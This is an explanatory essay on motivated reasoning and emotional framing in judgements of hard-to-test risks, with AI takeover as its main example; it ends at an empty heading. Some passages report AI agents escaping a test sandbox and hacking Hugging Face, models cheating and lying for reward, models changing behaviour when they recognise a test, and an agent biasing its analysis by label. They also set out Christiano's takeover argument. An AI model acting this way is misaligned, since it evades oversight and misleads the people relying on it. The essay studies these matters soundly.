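# Motivated reasoning about hard-to-test risks: telling emotional frames from substantive concerns

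## What makes a risk hard to test, and why motives matter there

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach, or avoid, a particular conclusion. When people reason this way about their health, investments or football teams, later events usually show them their mistakes. But for some risks, a person can believe for thirty years that a new technology will destroy civilisation, or that it never could, without any event settling the matter. The belief may follow the evidence as well as anyone could manage, or it may last because it meets an emotional need, and observers may struggle to tell which. A substantive concern is a worry that rests on reasons about the world and would change if those reasons changed. An emotional frame is a feeling, whatever its source, that shapes which facts stand out and how grave they seem. One person can have both about the same risk.

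In June 2025, a writer called Valentine raised this problem with a community that has warned about catastrophe from artificial intelligence for about two decades. *Consider chilling out in 2028* appeared on LessWrong, the online forum at the centre of that community. Valentine, a member since 2011, agreed that there was "a real concern" and some sound logic behind it. But the desperate tone seemed to Valentine to come from somewhere else, as though people were "excited and transfixed by the horror".

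Valentine's parents had lived through warnings about unbreathable air, population collapse, the millennium computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar, and they shrugged off each new one. Valentine's father held that people who cannot face their own deaths project the fear onto the world, and so turn plausible problems into existential ones. Valentine was less sure that fear of death explained it, and suggested very early trauma as another possible source. On either account, the feeling leads people to choose real problems and describe them for emotional effect. Because the problems are real, anyone who points out the feeling appears to be dismissing the danger.

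Valentine's practical complaint was that the community had spent those two decades trying to frighten people into giving money, joining the research or frightening others, and that people cannot live in alarm for that long without burning out or losing their scruples. Valentine did not ask anyone to stop at once, but proposed a review in 2028 if things still felt much as they had in 2025. Valentine also conceded that if the suspicion about motives is wrong, that might be hard to demonstrate, and that a reader confident in the case for AI risk could sensibly ignore the idea. The suspicion is therefore hard to test too, perhaps as hard as the risk.

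### What people fear from advanced AI

These AI systems are general-purpose, so one model can write software, answer medical questions and do mathematics. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. People worry about criminals or terrorists using such systems, but this dispute centres on the fear of losing control of them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the idea that AI systems might come to operate outside anyone's control if they learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Experts differ widely on how likely that is.

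Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks an AI takeover is quite likely. By a takeover he means that AI systems control what happens on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) set out the argument in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and models trained that way increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. AI is also starting to automate AI research, which could soon produce billions of agents that outdo the best humans at almost everything. If those agents pursued their own goals, they might try to take over and succeed. In a lecture in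 Toronto on 9 November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk" of a takeover within three years.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks that underlie modern AI. He said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take an intermediate position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology does.

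Christiano and LeCun disagree about the same event. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity task when the agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, and the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. LeCun blamed bad engineering. He said the agents did what people had asked, and the sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed".

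### Questions that science can pose and not answer

A risk is hard to test when it is a possible catastrophe that has never happened, when decisive evidence might come only with the harm itself, and when early signs are consistent with both danger and safety. Loss of control over AI has all three features.

An insurer can price a car policy using data from millions of earlier drivers. Nobody can do that for an AI takeover because, as Christiano said in the lecture, there is no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases. Because the evidence comes late, governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international panel of experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

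People read the Hugging Face hack, an early sign, both ways, and reassuring signs are ambiguous too. Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has found that its models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour in it. An unsafe model that recognises a test might therefore behave as well in it as a safe one.

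The problem predates AI: Alvin Weinberg's *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. In its leading example, experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators then accepted, should raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. Confirming so small a rise by direct experiment would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level and 195 million at 60 per cent.

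Weinberg's other example is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers could estimate it by working through chains of component failures, and might get about one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking that figure would mean, say, running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, long enough to expect roughly one accident. The estimate might also be incomplete, since nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way for a reactor to fail. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have less to work with than the engineers, who had failure statistics for the parts. Christiano says that no quantitative model exists that could estimate the probability of a takeover.

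A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had conflated questions science can never settle with questions it cannot settle yet. The objection is a good one and matters for AI, because researchers can now test some of the disputed questions that they previously could not, such as whether a model will deceive its testers. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and named deception and cheating among the early signs since observed. However, this evidence does not settle the whole dispute. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but judged this enough to justify monitoring the abilities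 that would make them possible.

### Degrees of belief, and what moves them

When there are no frequencies to count, people usually interpret "a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe" as a degree of belief, a measure of how confident the speaker is. Weather forecasters also work with degrees of belief. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, used the phrase "degree of belief" to describe the probability that a forecaster attaches to a range of temperatures. The rain forecast deserves more trust than the catastrophe forecast because people can score it. If it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which a forecaster said 30 per cent, the numbers are reliable; if it rains on 60, the forecaster finds out and adjusts. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, drew on American forecasting programmes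 and concluded that weather forecasters can produce reliable probabilities. Forecasters of extinction can't check and adjust their probabilities this way, because they have no record of repeated outcomes and would not survive an extinction to learn from it.

Evidence changes a degree of belief through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule is short:

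odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose you wake up thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that it rained overnight, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then you see that the street is wet. The street is wet after 95 per cent of rainy nights and, because a cleaning truck sometimes comes by, after 19 per cent of dry ones. A wet street is therefore five times as likely after a rainy night as after a dry one, so the odds become 5 to 4 and the chance that it rained rises to about 56 per cent. If you had instead seen a grey sky, and the sky in your town is grey on six mornings in ten whether or not it rained, the ratio would be 1. However gloomy the sky looked, your belief should stay at 20 per cent.

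The same calculation shows that a quiet period is weak evidence about the chance of a rare catastrophe. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. If a sceptic said 1 per cent for the same three years and they passed safely, Christiano's figure would have given that outcome a probability of 0.85 and the sceptic's 0.99, a ratio of about 0.86. Someone who began evenly split between the two figures would move only from 50 to 46 per cent for Christiano's. Daily rain forecasts are easier to test because they can be checked repeatedly. If one forecaster said 15 per cent and another 1 per cent every day for thirty days, and no rain fell, the evidence would favour the second by nearly 100 to 1 (treating the days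 as independent).

The same fraction helps interpret the Hugging Face hack. Christiano told the Toronto audience that recent months had brought roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad happened. This implies that the top of the fraction, the chance of such incidents if a takeover is coming, is high. The bottom is the chance of the same incidents if no takeover is coming, and LeCun's point about leaky sandboxes implies that this is high too. If both are right, the ratio is near 1, and the hack alone should not much change anyone's estimate of the chance of a takeover. It does bear on narrower claims, such as the claim that present-day agents never attack outside systems unless someone tells them to. LeCun's point also explains only how the agents got out, not what more capable agents would do once they were out.

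### Whether the risk is real, and why someone believes it

Valentine's post comes close to confusing two questions but mostly keeps them separate. The first is whether the risk is real, which depends on AI systems, the training that shapes them, and the companies and governments that are supposed to contain them. The second is why a given person believes or disbelieves in the risk, which depends on their history, their friends, their income, and what they would lose by changing their mind. Answering the second question doesn't settle the first, just as a person can have a tumour whether they are a hypochondriac or never think about their health.

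In a single interview, LeCun mixed claims about the risk with claims about people's motives and state of mind. His remarks about sandboxes concern the risk. But he also told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", that some of those inside the AI companies suffer from "paranoia", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "deluded". Even if all of that were true, it would not change how much the sandboxes leak. LeCun is also building an AI company and has reasons to want a calm public, but that is no better as an argument about sandboxes. Infobae relays a more careful comment from the technology site Gizmodo, which observed that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do it, but thought it cynical to stop at that explanation.

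Motives still matter because people sometimes have to estimate a likelihood ratio without data. For the wet street, you could count how often it was wet on mornings with and without rain. For the Hugging Face hack, nobody can count worlds that ended in takeover and worlds that did not, so each side has to judge both probabilities for itself. Hope or dread could bias that judgement a lot, and no later result would reveal the bias. A rain forecaster who hated to spoil people's weekends would discover a similar bias within a season by comparing forecasts with the weather.

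The pressure can push people towards calm as easily as towards alarm. Weinberg described how, in the United States, each unlikely reactor failure seemed more plausible once the public began to discuss it, so engineers kept adding safety systems. Soviet engineers, who had no public to answer to, held that the worst accident in their pressurised-water reactors was not credible, and for years built them without containment shells. Weinberg thought the American habit was better on balance.

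In the dispute over low-level radiation, Weinberg noticed that neither the critics nor the nuclear scientists who opposed them would say the question was unresolvable. He thought a scientist's essential job in such a dispute was to make clear where science ends. That often takes a "selfless honesty" that people with a position or status to maintain find hard to exercise.

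## Motivated reasoning: how it works and how it is detected

Few people can believe something just because they want it to be true. Someone who wants to believe that advanced AI is harmless still needs reasons, as does someone who wants to believe that it will end the world. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, built an influential psychological theory around this need. Kunda counts any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning as a motive. This includes both accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Directional goals produce motivated reasoning in the usual, narrower sense.

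Directional goals have a limit, on Kunda's account, because people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer and accept the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. A student who hopes to do well may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may develop a theory of why their personality suits them to study. The student does not notice passing over knowledge that would support the opposite conclusion, and so keeps an "illusion of objectivity". People often accept an unwelcome conclusion when they face strong arguments for it.

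How much a wish can influence a belief therefore depends on how clear the evidence is. A football supporter can't believe for long that a losing team won on Saturday, but can easily believe that the referee was biased. Most of the questions in the dispute over AI catastrophe are also hard to settle with evidence.

### How a wish steers an inquiry

What people want to believe can change the question they ask before they look at any evidence. Suppose two people read about the Hugging Face hack. One hopes to stay calm and asks whether the hack proves that a takeover is coming, which it doesn't. The other is committed to alarm and asks whether the hack is the kind of thing one would see before a takeover, which it is. Both answers are true, but neither gives the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the hack would be if a takeover were coming with how likely it would be if one weren't.

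The calm reader may then consult engineers who can explain leaky sandboxes, while the alarmed reader looks through lists of earlier incidents. Kunda's review deals mainly with how people search their own memories, and leaves out studies of which people and information they choose to observe. But a one-sided reading list can distort a conclusion much as one-sided recall does.

People may also search a study for errors when they dislike its conclusion, but only skim it when they like the conclusion. Nearly every study has some errors, so they soon know of many flaws in the studies they dislike and few in the ones they like, and all of those flaws may be real.

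People may also stop searching sooner when they like what they have found. Suppose that expert articles on some question are evenly divided and a reader takes them in random order. If the reader stops as soon as the welcome articles outnumber the unwelcome ones, or after five articles at most, they will finish with more welcome articles than unwelcome ones 69 per cent of the time. For someone who reads all five regardless, the figure is 50 per cent. Kunda discusses a theory by the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues that people with different goals follow much the same line of thought but "freeze" it at different points. Kunda thought that goals could also lead people to different beliefs and rules from the start.

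Wanting to be accurate can improve people's judgement, but not always. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In some of these studies, this worked only if people knew they would have to justify their judgements before they saw the evidence. Trying to be accurate can even make judgement worse. In one experiment, people who were trying harder to be accurate let irrelevant details influence their predictions more.

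### Lies, mistakes and confirmation bias

Motivated reasoners believe their own exaggerations, so checking whether they are sincere will not reveal the problem. They differ in this from liars, such as a fundraiser who exaggerates a danger to donors while privately thinking it is remote.

Ordinary mistakes do not depend on what a person wants, even when they are systematic. For example, people often adjust their beliefs too little when they get new evidence, whether the news is good or bad.

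Confirmation bias is harder to separate from motivated reasoning. It favours what a person already believes, whereas motivated reasoning favours what the person wants to believe. In elections, both usually push the same way, because supporters tend to expect their own side to win. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, researchers separated them by studying people whose hopes and expectations differed. PsyPost reported that most Trump supporters who expected Clinton to win gave no extra weight to polls that confirmed the expectation, and neither did most Clinton supporters who expected Trump to win. People changed their minds most when the new information favoured the result they wanted. Someone who expects and dreads an AI catastrophe is in a similar position, since confirmation bias would push that person towards alarm and the wish to be safe would push towards calm.

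### Why honest readers can look biased

Critics in the 1970s argued that they could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without appealing to motives. People who draw flattering conclusions about themselves, they said, may simply find those conclusions more plausible given what they already believe. Kunda's article was partly a reply to these critics. A more exact version of their objection is that someone who holds a belief strongly because of past evidence will respond to new evidence much as someone who holds it strongly because of a wish. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, trace this version back at least to Koehler (1993) and also find it in Druckman and McGrath (2019).

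For example, Anna and Ben read a study that concludes that a certain safety test misses dangerous AI models. Before reading it, Anna thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the test misses them, and Ben thought 20 per cent. They agree that the study is as likely to be careful as careless, that a careful study always gets the right answer, and that a careless study's answer is a coin flip.

Anna thinks a careful study had an 80 per cent chance of reaching this conclusion and a careless one 50 per cent. The ratio is 1.6, so her confidence that the study is careful rises from 50 to 62 per cent. Ben thinks a careful study had only a 20 per cent chance of reaching it, so his ratio is 0.4 and his confidence that the study is careful falls from 50 to 29 per cent. If the study had reached the opposite conclusion, they would have swapped ratings. An onlooker who saw each of them praise the study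 they agreed with might think both were biased, but both followed the likelihood-ratio rule exactly. Researchers call reasoning that follows this rule Bayesian. Both also became more confident in the study's conclusion, Anna going from 80 to 92 per cent and Ben from 20 to 43.

Carla thought the chance was 50 per cent, but she has campaigned against the test and wants it to fail. Given her starting belief, a careful study and a careless one were equally likely to reach this conclusion, so she has learned nothing about the study's quality and should stay at 50 per cent. If she says 62, her wish has influenced her rating. But 62 is also Anna's honest answer, so an onlooker who sees only the rating can't distinguish Carla's bias from Anna's honest reasoning. Asking for their starting beliefs is only a limited help, because Anna's 80 per cent could itself come from years of wishful reading.

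Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard experimental designs often change more than people's motives, even though both assign people to groups at random. In one, researchers describe a study's methods identically to everyone but vary whether its conclusion is politically welcome. In the other, they vary which party endorses a piece of information. A Democrat who reads that a study reached a Republican conclusion may find it less convincing because it is unwelcome or because it is surprising given the Democrat's other beliefs.

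A famous experiment on numerical skill has this weakness. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic showed 1,111 Americans a small table of invented results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among patients who did not use it 107 got better and 21 got worse. Although 223 is the largest number, only 75 per cent of the users improved, against 84 per cent of the others, so the cream did harm. Other participants saw the same numbers as results for cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately, but on the gun table their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right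 when it suited their politics than when it did not, compared with a gap of 25 points for less numerate partisans.

Kahan and colleagues concluded that able people use their ability to protect their group's views, a theory called identity-protective cognition. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2022), in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, call the theory prominent, and the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* attributes polarisation over climate change, gun control and nuclear power to this kind of reasoning. If the theory is right, expertise would be poor protection against motivated reasoning in the AI dispute, where both sides have many experts. But readers with no motive might also recheck a table that seems to show something surprising, and numerate readers gain more from rechecking.

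The finding that numerical skill strengthens politically motivated reasoning has also replicated poorly. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that politics affected people's answers but did not find that the effect grew with numerical skill. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. Current evidence gives no good reason to suspect an AI researcher of being more or less biased than other people just because the researcher is clever.

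### Experiments that can tell them apart

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided the look-alike problem by putting every participant in Carla's position. Participants answered numerical questions, each time giving a guess they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, as 54 per million and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants then received a message claiming either that the true answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower. The message came at random from True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and participants could earn money by correctly judging which source had sent it.

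By a participant's own account, the answer was as likely to be higher as lower. True News and Fake News were therefore equally likely to send either message, and a Bayesian would trust "higher" and "lower" equally. Thaler expected Republicans to want to believe that killings had risen under Obama, and Democrats to want to believe that they had not. His model of what such a wish does adds one term to the rule for changing a degree of belief:

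odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio × effect of the motive

For someone with no motive, the last term is 1. The experiment also holds the likelihood ratio at 1, so a consistent difference in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages is evidence of the motive. Confirmation bias and sluggish updating should not produce this difference, since they would affect both messages equally.

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analysed the answers of 897 Americans who preferred one party and had passed attention checks. On political topics, they thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that did not (standard error 0.6). The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics when each was analysed separately, and it was wider among stronger partisans. Compared with messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude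 of the centre of the United States, people trusted messages that suited their party about 4 points more and those that did not about 5 points less. On political topics, they even trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News, because their first guesses had often erred in the direction of their wishes, and a false message tells someone whose guess is too high that the answer is higher still.

Thaler checked several other explanations. Participants might have been cheering for their party instead of reporting what they thought, but when half of them could revise their guesses, they moved more readily towards welcome messages, as people who trusted those messages would. They might have skewed their first guesses to earn more on the second task, but they scored about the same in the opening round, before they knew there would be a second task. It remains possible that people guess hastily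 at first and drift towards their party's view when they think again, although participants spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones. A preregistered replication with new participants a year later produced the same main findings.

The effect is modest. Average trust was about 57 per cent, so a shift of 4 or 5 points changes the odds by a factor of roughly 1.2 in either direction. But evidence about a hard-to-test risk can be just as weak. Three years without a catastrophe should change the odds between Christiano's estimate of 15 per cent and a sceptic's 1 per cent by a factor of less than 1.2. A motive as strong as the average partisan's in this experiment could cancel out that evidence, although nobody has measured how strong people's motives about AI are.

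Thaler's method needs a question with an answer the experimenter can look up, so researchers can't use it to study beliefs about the chance of an AI takeover. Its messages are also unlike what people read in newspapers. Little and Nunnari used more natural material and tested whether the order in which people receive information affects their beliefs. A Bayesian would reach the same belief whatever the order. If a wish distorts how people read evidence, the distortion should be greater when they already have the wish as they read than when they acquire it afterward.

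Little and Nunnari gave people arguments about real American ballot propositions and told them, either before or after the arguments, which party's politicians supported each proposition. An endorsement from their own party swayed people more than twice as much as a favourable argument did. But it had no more influence when it came before the arguments than when it came after, so the result is not clear evidence of motivated reasoning. In a second study, the researchers told people nothing about parties and randomly assigned them to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the evidence, those arguing in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. The difference was nearly 12 per cent among people who knew their side before they read.

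Little and Nunnari suggest that activists and politicians are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, so having to defend a camp may distort how people read evidence more than belonging to it does. This is a reason to watch people who write and lecture about AI risk, on either side, more closely than their readers. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, a 2025 article in the British Journal of Political Science, also argues that earlier research does not show partisan motivated reasoning to be pervasive or inevitable.

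Motivated reasoning would be easier to detect if every step were recorded, and researchers can do this with AI agents. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents 20,000 invented health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The data were identical each time, but the exposure was sometimes labelled alcohol, which the agents already thought a likely cause, and sometimes COVID-19 vaccination, which they thought an unlikely one. The exposure did cause cancer in the data, but wrongly adjusting for events that came after the exposure could make the harm look smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 chose this faulty analysis in 6 per cent of runs about alcohol and 66 per cent of runs about vaccines. After finding the correct analysis, it ran on average about one more command when the label was alcohol and more than four when the label was vaccination.

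This could still be honest reasoning from different starting beliefs, if the agent thought that alcohol and vaccines called for different methods. Yang therefore built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same faulty adjustment made it look harmful. Another agent, GLM-5.2, had chosen the faulty analysis more often for vaccines in the original data. In the reversed data, it chose that analysis in 20 per cent of alcohol runs and never for vaccines, so its choice of method followed the result. GPT-5.6 Sol never settled on the faulty analysis in either dataset. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, and defines motivated reasoning as protecting an existing belief, which is closer to confirmation bias than to wishful thinking. Still, reversing the data is a far better test than looking at conclusions alone. The same test can't be run on someone who forecasts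 AI, because nobody has a log of the articles they opened and closed over ten years or can rerun those years with the evidence reversed.

### When the answer is frightening

In the political experiments, people wanted the answer that made their party look good. Hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, so it is less obvious which way a motive would bias someone's estimate of its probability. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested this with electric shocks.

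Researchers in Amsterdam attached a stimulator to one wrist of each of sixty participants and set the shock at a level that person rated 7 to 9 on a ten-point pain scale. Participants then saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. After one of the two tilts, a shock followed within eight seconds one time in three. The answer did not affect the shock, and accurate answers could earn money, so participants did best by reporting what they saw. They were right about 72 per cent of the time when the pattern was harmless and 69 per cent when it was threatening. On the hardest patterns, the gap was about 8 percentage points.

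The researchers repeated the finding with 50 more people, then moved online and replaced the shocks with losses of money.

| What people faced | Participants | Drop in accuracy when the pattern was bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock, one tilted pattern | 60 | 4 points |
| Loss of money, one tilted pattern | 221 | 17 points |
| Loss of money, eight patterns in sequence | 426 | 4 points |
| Loss of money, coloured dots | 407 | 8 points |
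| Certain loss of money if the pattern appeared | 300 | 14 points |
| Missing a gain instead of suffering a loss | 300 | 5 points in the opposite direction |

The average drop over the first four experiments was 8.3 points. The last two rows come from a single experiment in which both groups faced the same possible earnings and only the description differed. When the researchers described the money as a possible gain, people became slightly pessimistic. This may explain why earlier laboratory studies, nearly all of which used gains, found little or no wishful thinking.

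Engelmann and colleagues had expected people to trade the comfort of a false belief against its cost. In their model,

wishful thinking = (2 × anxiety × chance of shock × harm from shock) ÷ (reward for accuracy + 2 × mental cost of self-deception)

where anxiety means how strongly a person feels dread in advance. The mental cost rises as the evidence gets clearer, so the model predicts more wishful thinking when a pattern is ambiguous, and all four experiments bore that out. It also predicts less wishful thinking when accuracy pays better and more when the threat is worse. Neither prediction did well. Raising the reward as much as 200-fold made no overall difference, and raising the loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious without significantly widening the gap. People seem to deceive themselves about as far as the evidence lets them, without weighing what it costs.

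The dot task showed that checking the evidence restrains wishful thinking. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could count them if they chose. Among those who sometimes counted, a bigger reward reduced wishful thinking, and the few who always counted showed no significant wishful thinking. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence* reports a similar result from two large political experiments, in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party endorsements but effortful thinking alone did not. The risk of an AI takeover can't be checked as directly as the color of the dots.

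These results count against the idea that people are motivated to believe in doom. Dread alone made people think the dreaded outcome less likely, especially when the evidence was unclear. Anyone who explains alarm about AI by motives therefore has to identify some other benefit of the belief that outweighs the comfort of disbelief. Engelmann and colleagues looked at one candidate, defensive pessimism, which means expecting the worst to soften the blow. People who reported more of it tended to show less wishful thinking, but the link was weak and became statistically significant only when the researchers excluded participants who had found the instructions difficult.

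Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but some had the opposite bias. A person's score in one half of the trials predicted their score in the other half fairly well (the correlation was around 0.5). A movement that attracts worriers could therefore end up with many people who are biased towards expecting the worst.

A laboratory shock also bears only a limited resemblance to the end of civilisation. The shock was seconds away, the participants could do nothing about it, and they faced no pressure from friends over which way they thought the stripes tilted. Someone who never thinks about AI takeover, or finds it too abstract to be frightening, gets no relief from disbelieving in it, so their calm needs another explanation.

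Motivated alarm may more plausibly come from arguing a position than from wishing for disaster. Little and Nunnari's participants came to favour positions they had been assigned at random, after a single session. A researcher or campaigner who defends the case for catastrophe every week could come to overestimate its strength. The same could happen to someone who argues every week that there is nothing to worry about.

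## Emotional frames: when a feeling is taken for evidence

A person who has slept badly may find a report on AI agents more ominous than they would have after a good night's sleep. They have mistaken an effect of tiredness for something they learned from the report. This isn't motivated reasoning, because they don't want a catastrophe and have no position to defend.

A feeling pushes people towards conclusions that match it, even ones they wish were false. In experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people who feared a shock became worse at recognizing the pattern that signalled it. People with anxiety disorders, by contrast, often treat their fear as a sign that danger is near.

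Emotion is incidental when its cause, such as a bad night or a quarrel with a landlord, is unrelated to what a person is judging. It is integral when it is a response to the matter itself, such as fear on reading how the agents got into Hugging Face. Incidental emotion isn't evidence about AI. Integral emotion might be, but a description can also frighten people for reasons that have little to do with how likely the event is.

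### Reading a mood as information

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published the classic experiments on this in 1983, in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In the first, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, wrote vivid accounts of a happy or sad event in their lives, and then rated their overall satisfaction with life. The experimenters told some students that the room had made others tense and depressed, told some that it had made others elated, and told the rest nothing about side effects.

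The story about the room distinguished between two explanations. If sadness lowers people's satisfaction by bringing other sad memories to mind, it should do so whatever they believe about the room. If people take their sadness as evidence about how their lives are going, the effect should disappear once they can blame the room, and it did. For students in a happy mood, the story made no difference.

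Looking back after twenty years, Schwarz and Clore (2003) explained in *Mood as Information* that people judge many things by asking themselves, usually without noticing, "How do I feel about this?" They can then mistake a mood they already had for a reaction to what they are judging. Moods are easy to misread because people rarely have the cause in mind. Anger and fear are usually about something specific, so people are less likely to transfer them to something else, although anger that has faded may leave an irritable mood that isn't about anything in particular.

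The second experiment is more famous but has held up less well. Interviewers telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, and people reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) pointed out that the difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Other research puts the gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed in it at about 1.5 points. An Australian survey with 90,000 observations found an effect that Simonsohn describes as basically zero, and an American study of about a million people found none, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. A more recent Chinese study of nearly 30,000 people, interviewed repeatedly, did find slightly higher satisfaction on sunnier days, as reported in *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025).

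Simonsohn did not think these results refuted the theory behind the experiment. Schwarz had objected that the study was about how people explain their moods, and that the large surveys never measured mood. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the weather experiment is still poor evidence for it. Other laboratory work suggests that the effect of mood is limited. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021), researchers changed people's moods and found little or no effect on what they said about their work, health and personality. Mood can even push a judgement the other way. In an experiment described in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, people who had sat in a pleasant room rated their lives more highly but their own housing less highly, presumably because they compared it with the room.

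Estimates of risk matter more to the AI dispute than satisfaction with life. Gangemi, Dahò and Mancini (2021), in *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology*, describe experiments in which Gasper and Clore made some people sad and others happy. The sad group judged bad events more likely and more severe, including events that would not happen to them personally. However, a bad mood raised the estimates only of people who were generally anxious. A lasting tendency to feel anxious and trust the feeling is therefore a better candidate than a passing mood for explaining a belief that someone has held for twenty years.

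### Inferring danger from anxiety

Arntz, Rauner and van den Hout (1995) studied that tendency in *If I Feel Anxious, There Must Be Danger*. They gave short stories to four groups of patients with anxiety disorders and to 24 people without one. In one story, the reader is in a packed department store lift and is finding it harder to breathe. In two of the story's four endings, the lift gets stuck and people faint, while in the other two nothing dangerous happens. In one ending of each pair, the reader becomes very anxious, and in the other, the reader smiles because an attractive stranger has fallen into their arms. Participants then rated how dangerous the situation was.

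Everyone gave higher danger ratings when the lift got stuck. The patients also gave higher ratings when the ending mentioned anxiety, even though it added no fact about the lift, while the comparison group's ratings hardly changed. Patients did this even in stories unrelated to their own disorder, so a person with a fear of spiders also inferred danger from anxiety in a lift. Arntz and colleagues thought this could keep a disorder going, because anxiety makes a situation seem dangerous and the apparent danger causes more anxiety.

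Later studies give the idea moderate support. Paredes-Mealla, Martínez-Borba and colleagues (2022), in *Is there evidence that emotional reasoning processing underlies emotional disorders in adults?*, found only nine such studies and rated their quality as middling. The studies often tested students instead of patients. Those on anxiety mostly matched the original study's results, while the two on depression mostly found no difference between groups. In one study, 36 patients had cognitive behavioural therapy. Their anxiety fell, but only one of six measures of emotional reasoning also fell.

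The contrast between patients and healthy people may also be less sharp than it first appeared. Gangemi and colleagues describe a later experiment in which healthy people also inferred danger from anxiety, at least when the situation was safe. *Feelings-As-Embodied Information* suggests a rival explanation for the original result. Arntz and colleagues asked participants to imagine the events happening to them, and anxious people may simply have pictured the anxiety more vividly.

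Inferring danger from anxiety is sometimes reasonable. People can notice a smell or a sound they can't identify, and a usually calm person who becomes uneasy in a lift might be right to get out. The inference is unreliable for someone who feels anxious in most lifts, because nearly all of those lifts are safe.

Nobody has run this experiment on people who worry about AI. If some of them reason as the patients did, each frightening article would make the next seem more credible, and their alarm could grow without any new evidence. Calm could also reinforce itself if people take their lack of worry as a sign that there is nothing to worry about.

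### The affect heuristic

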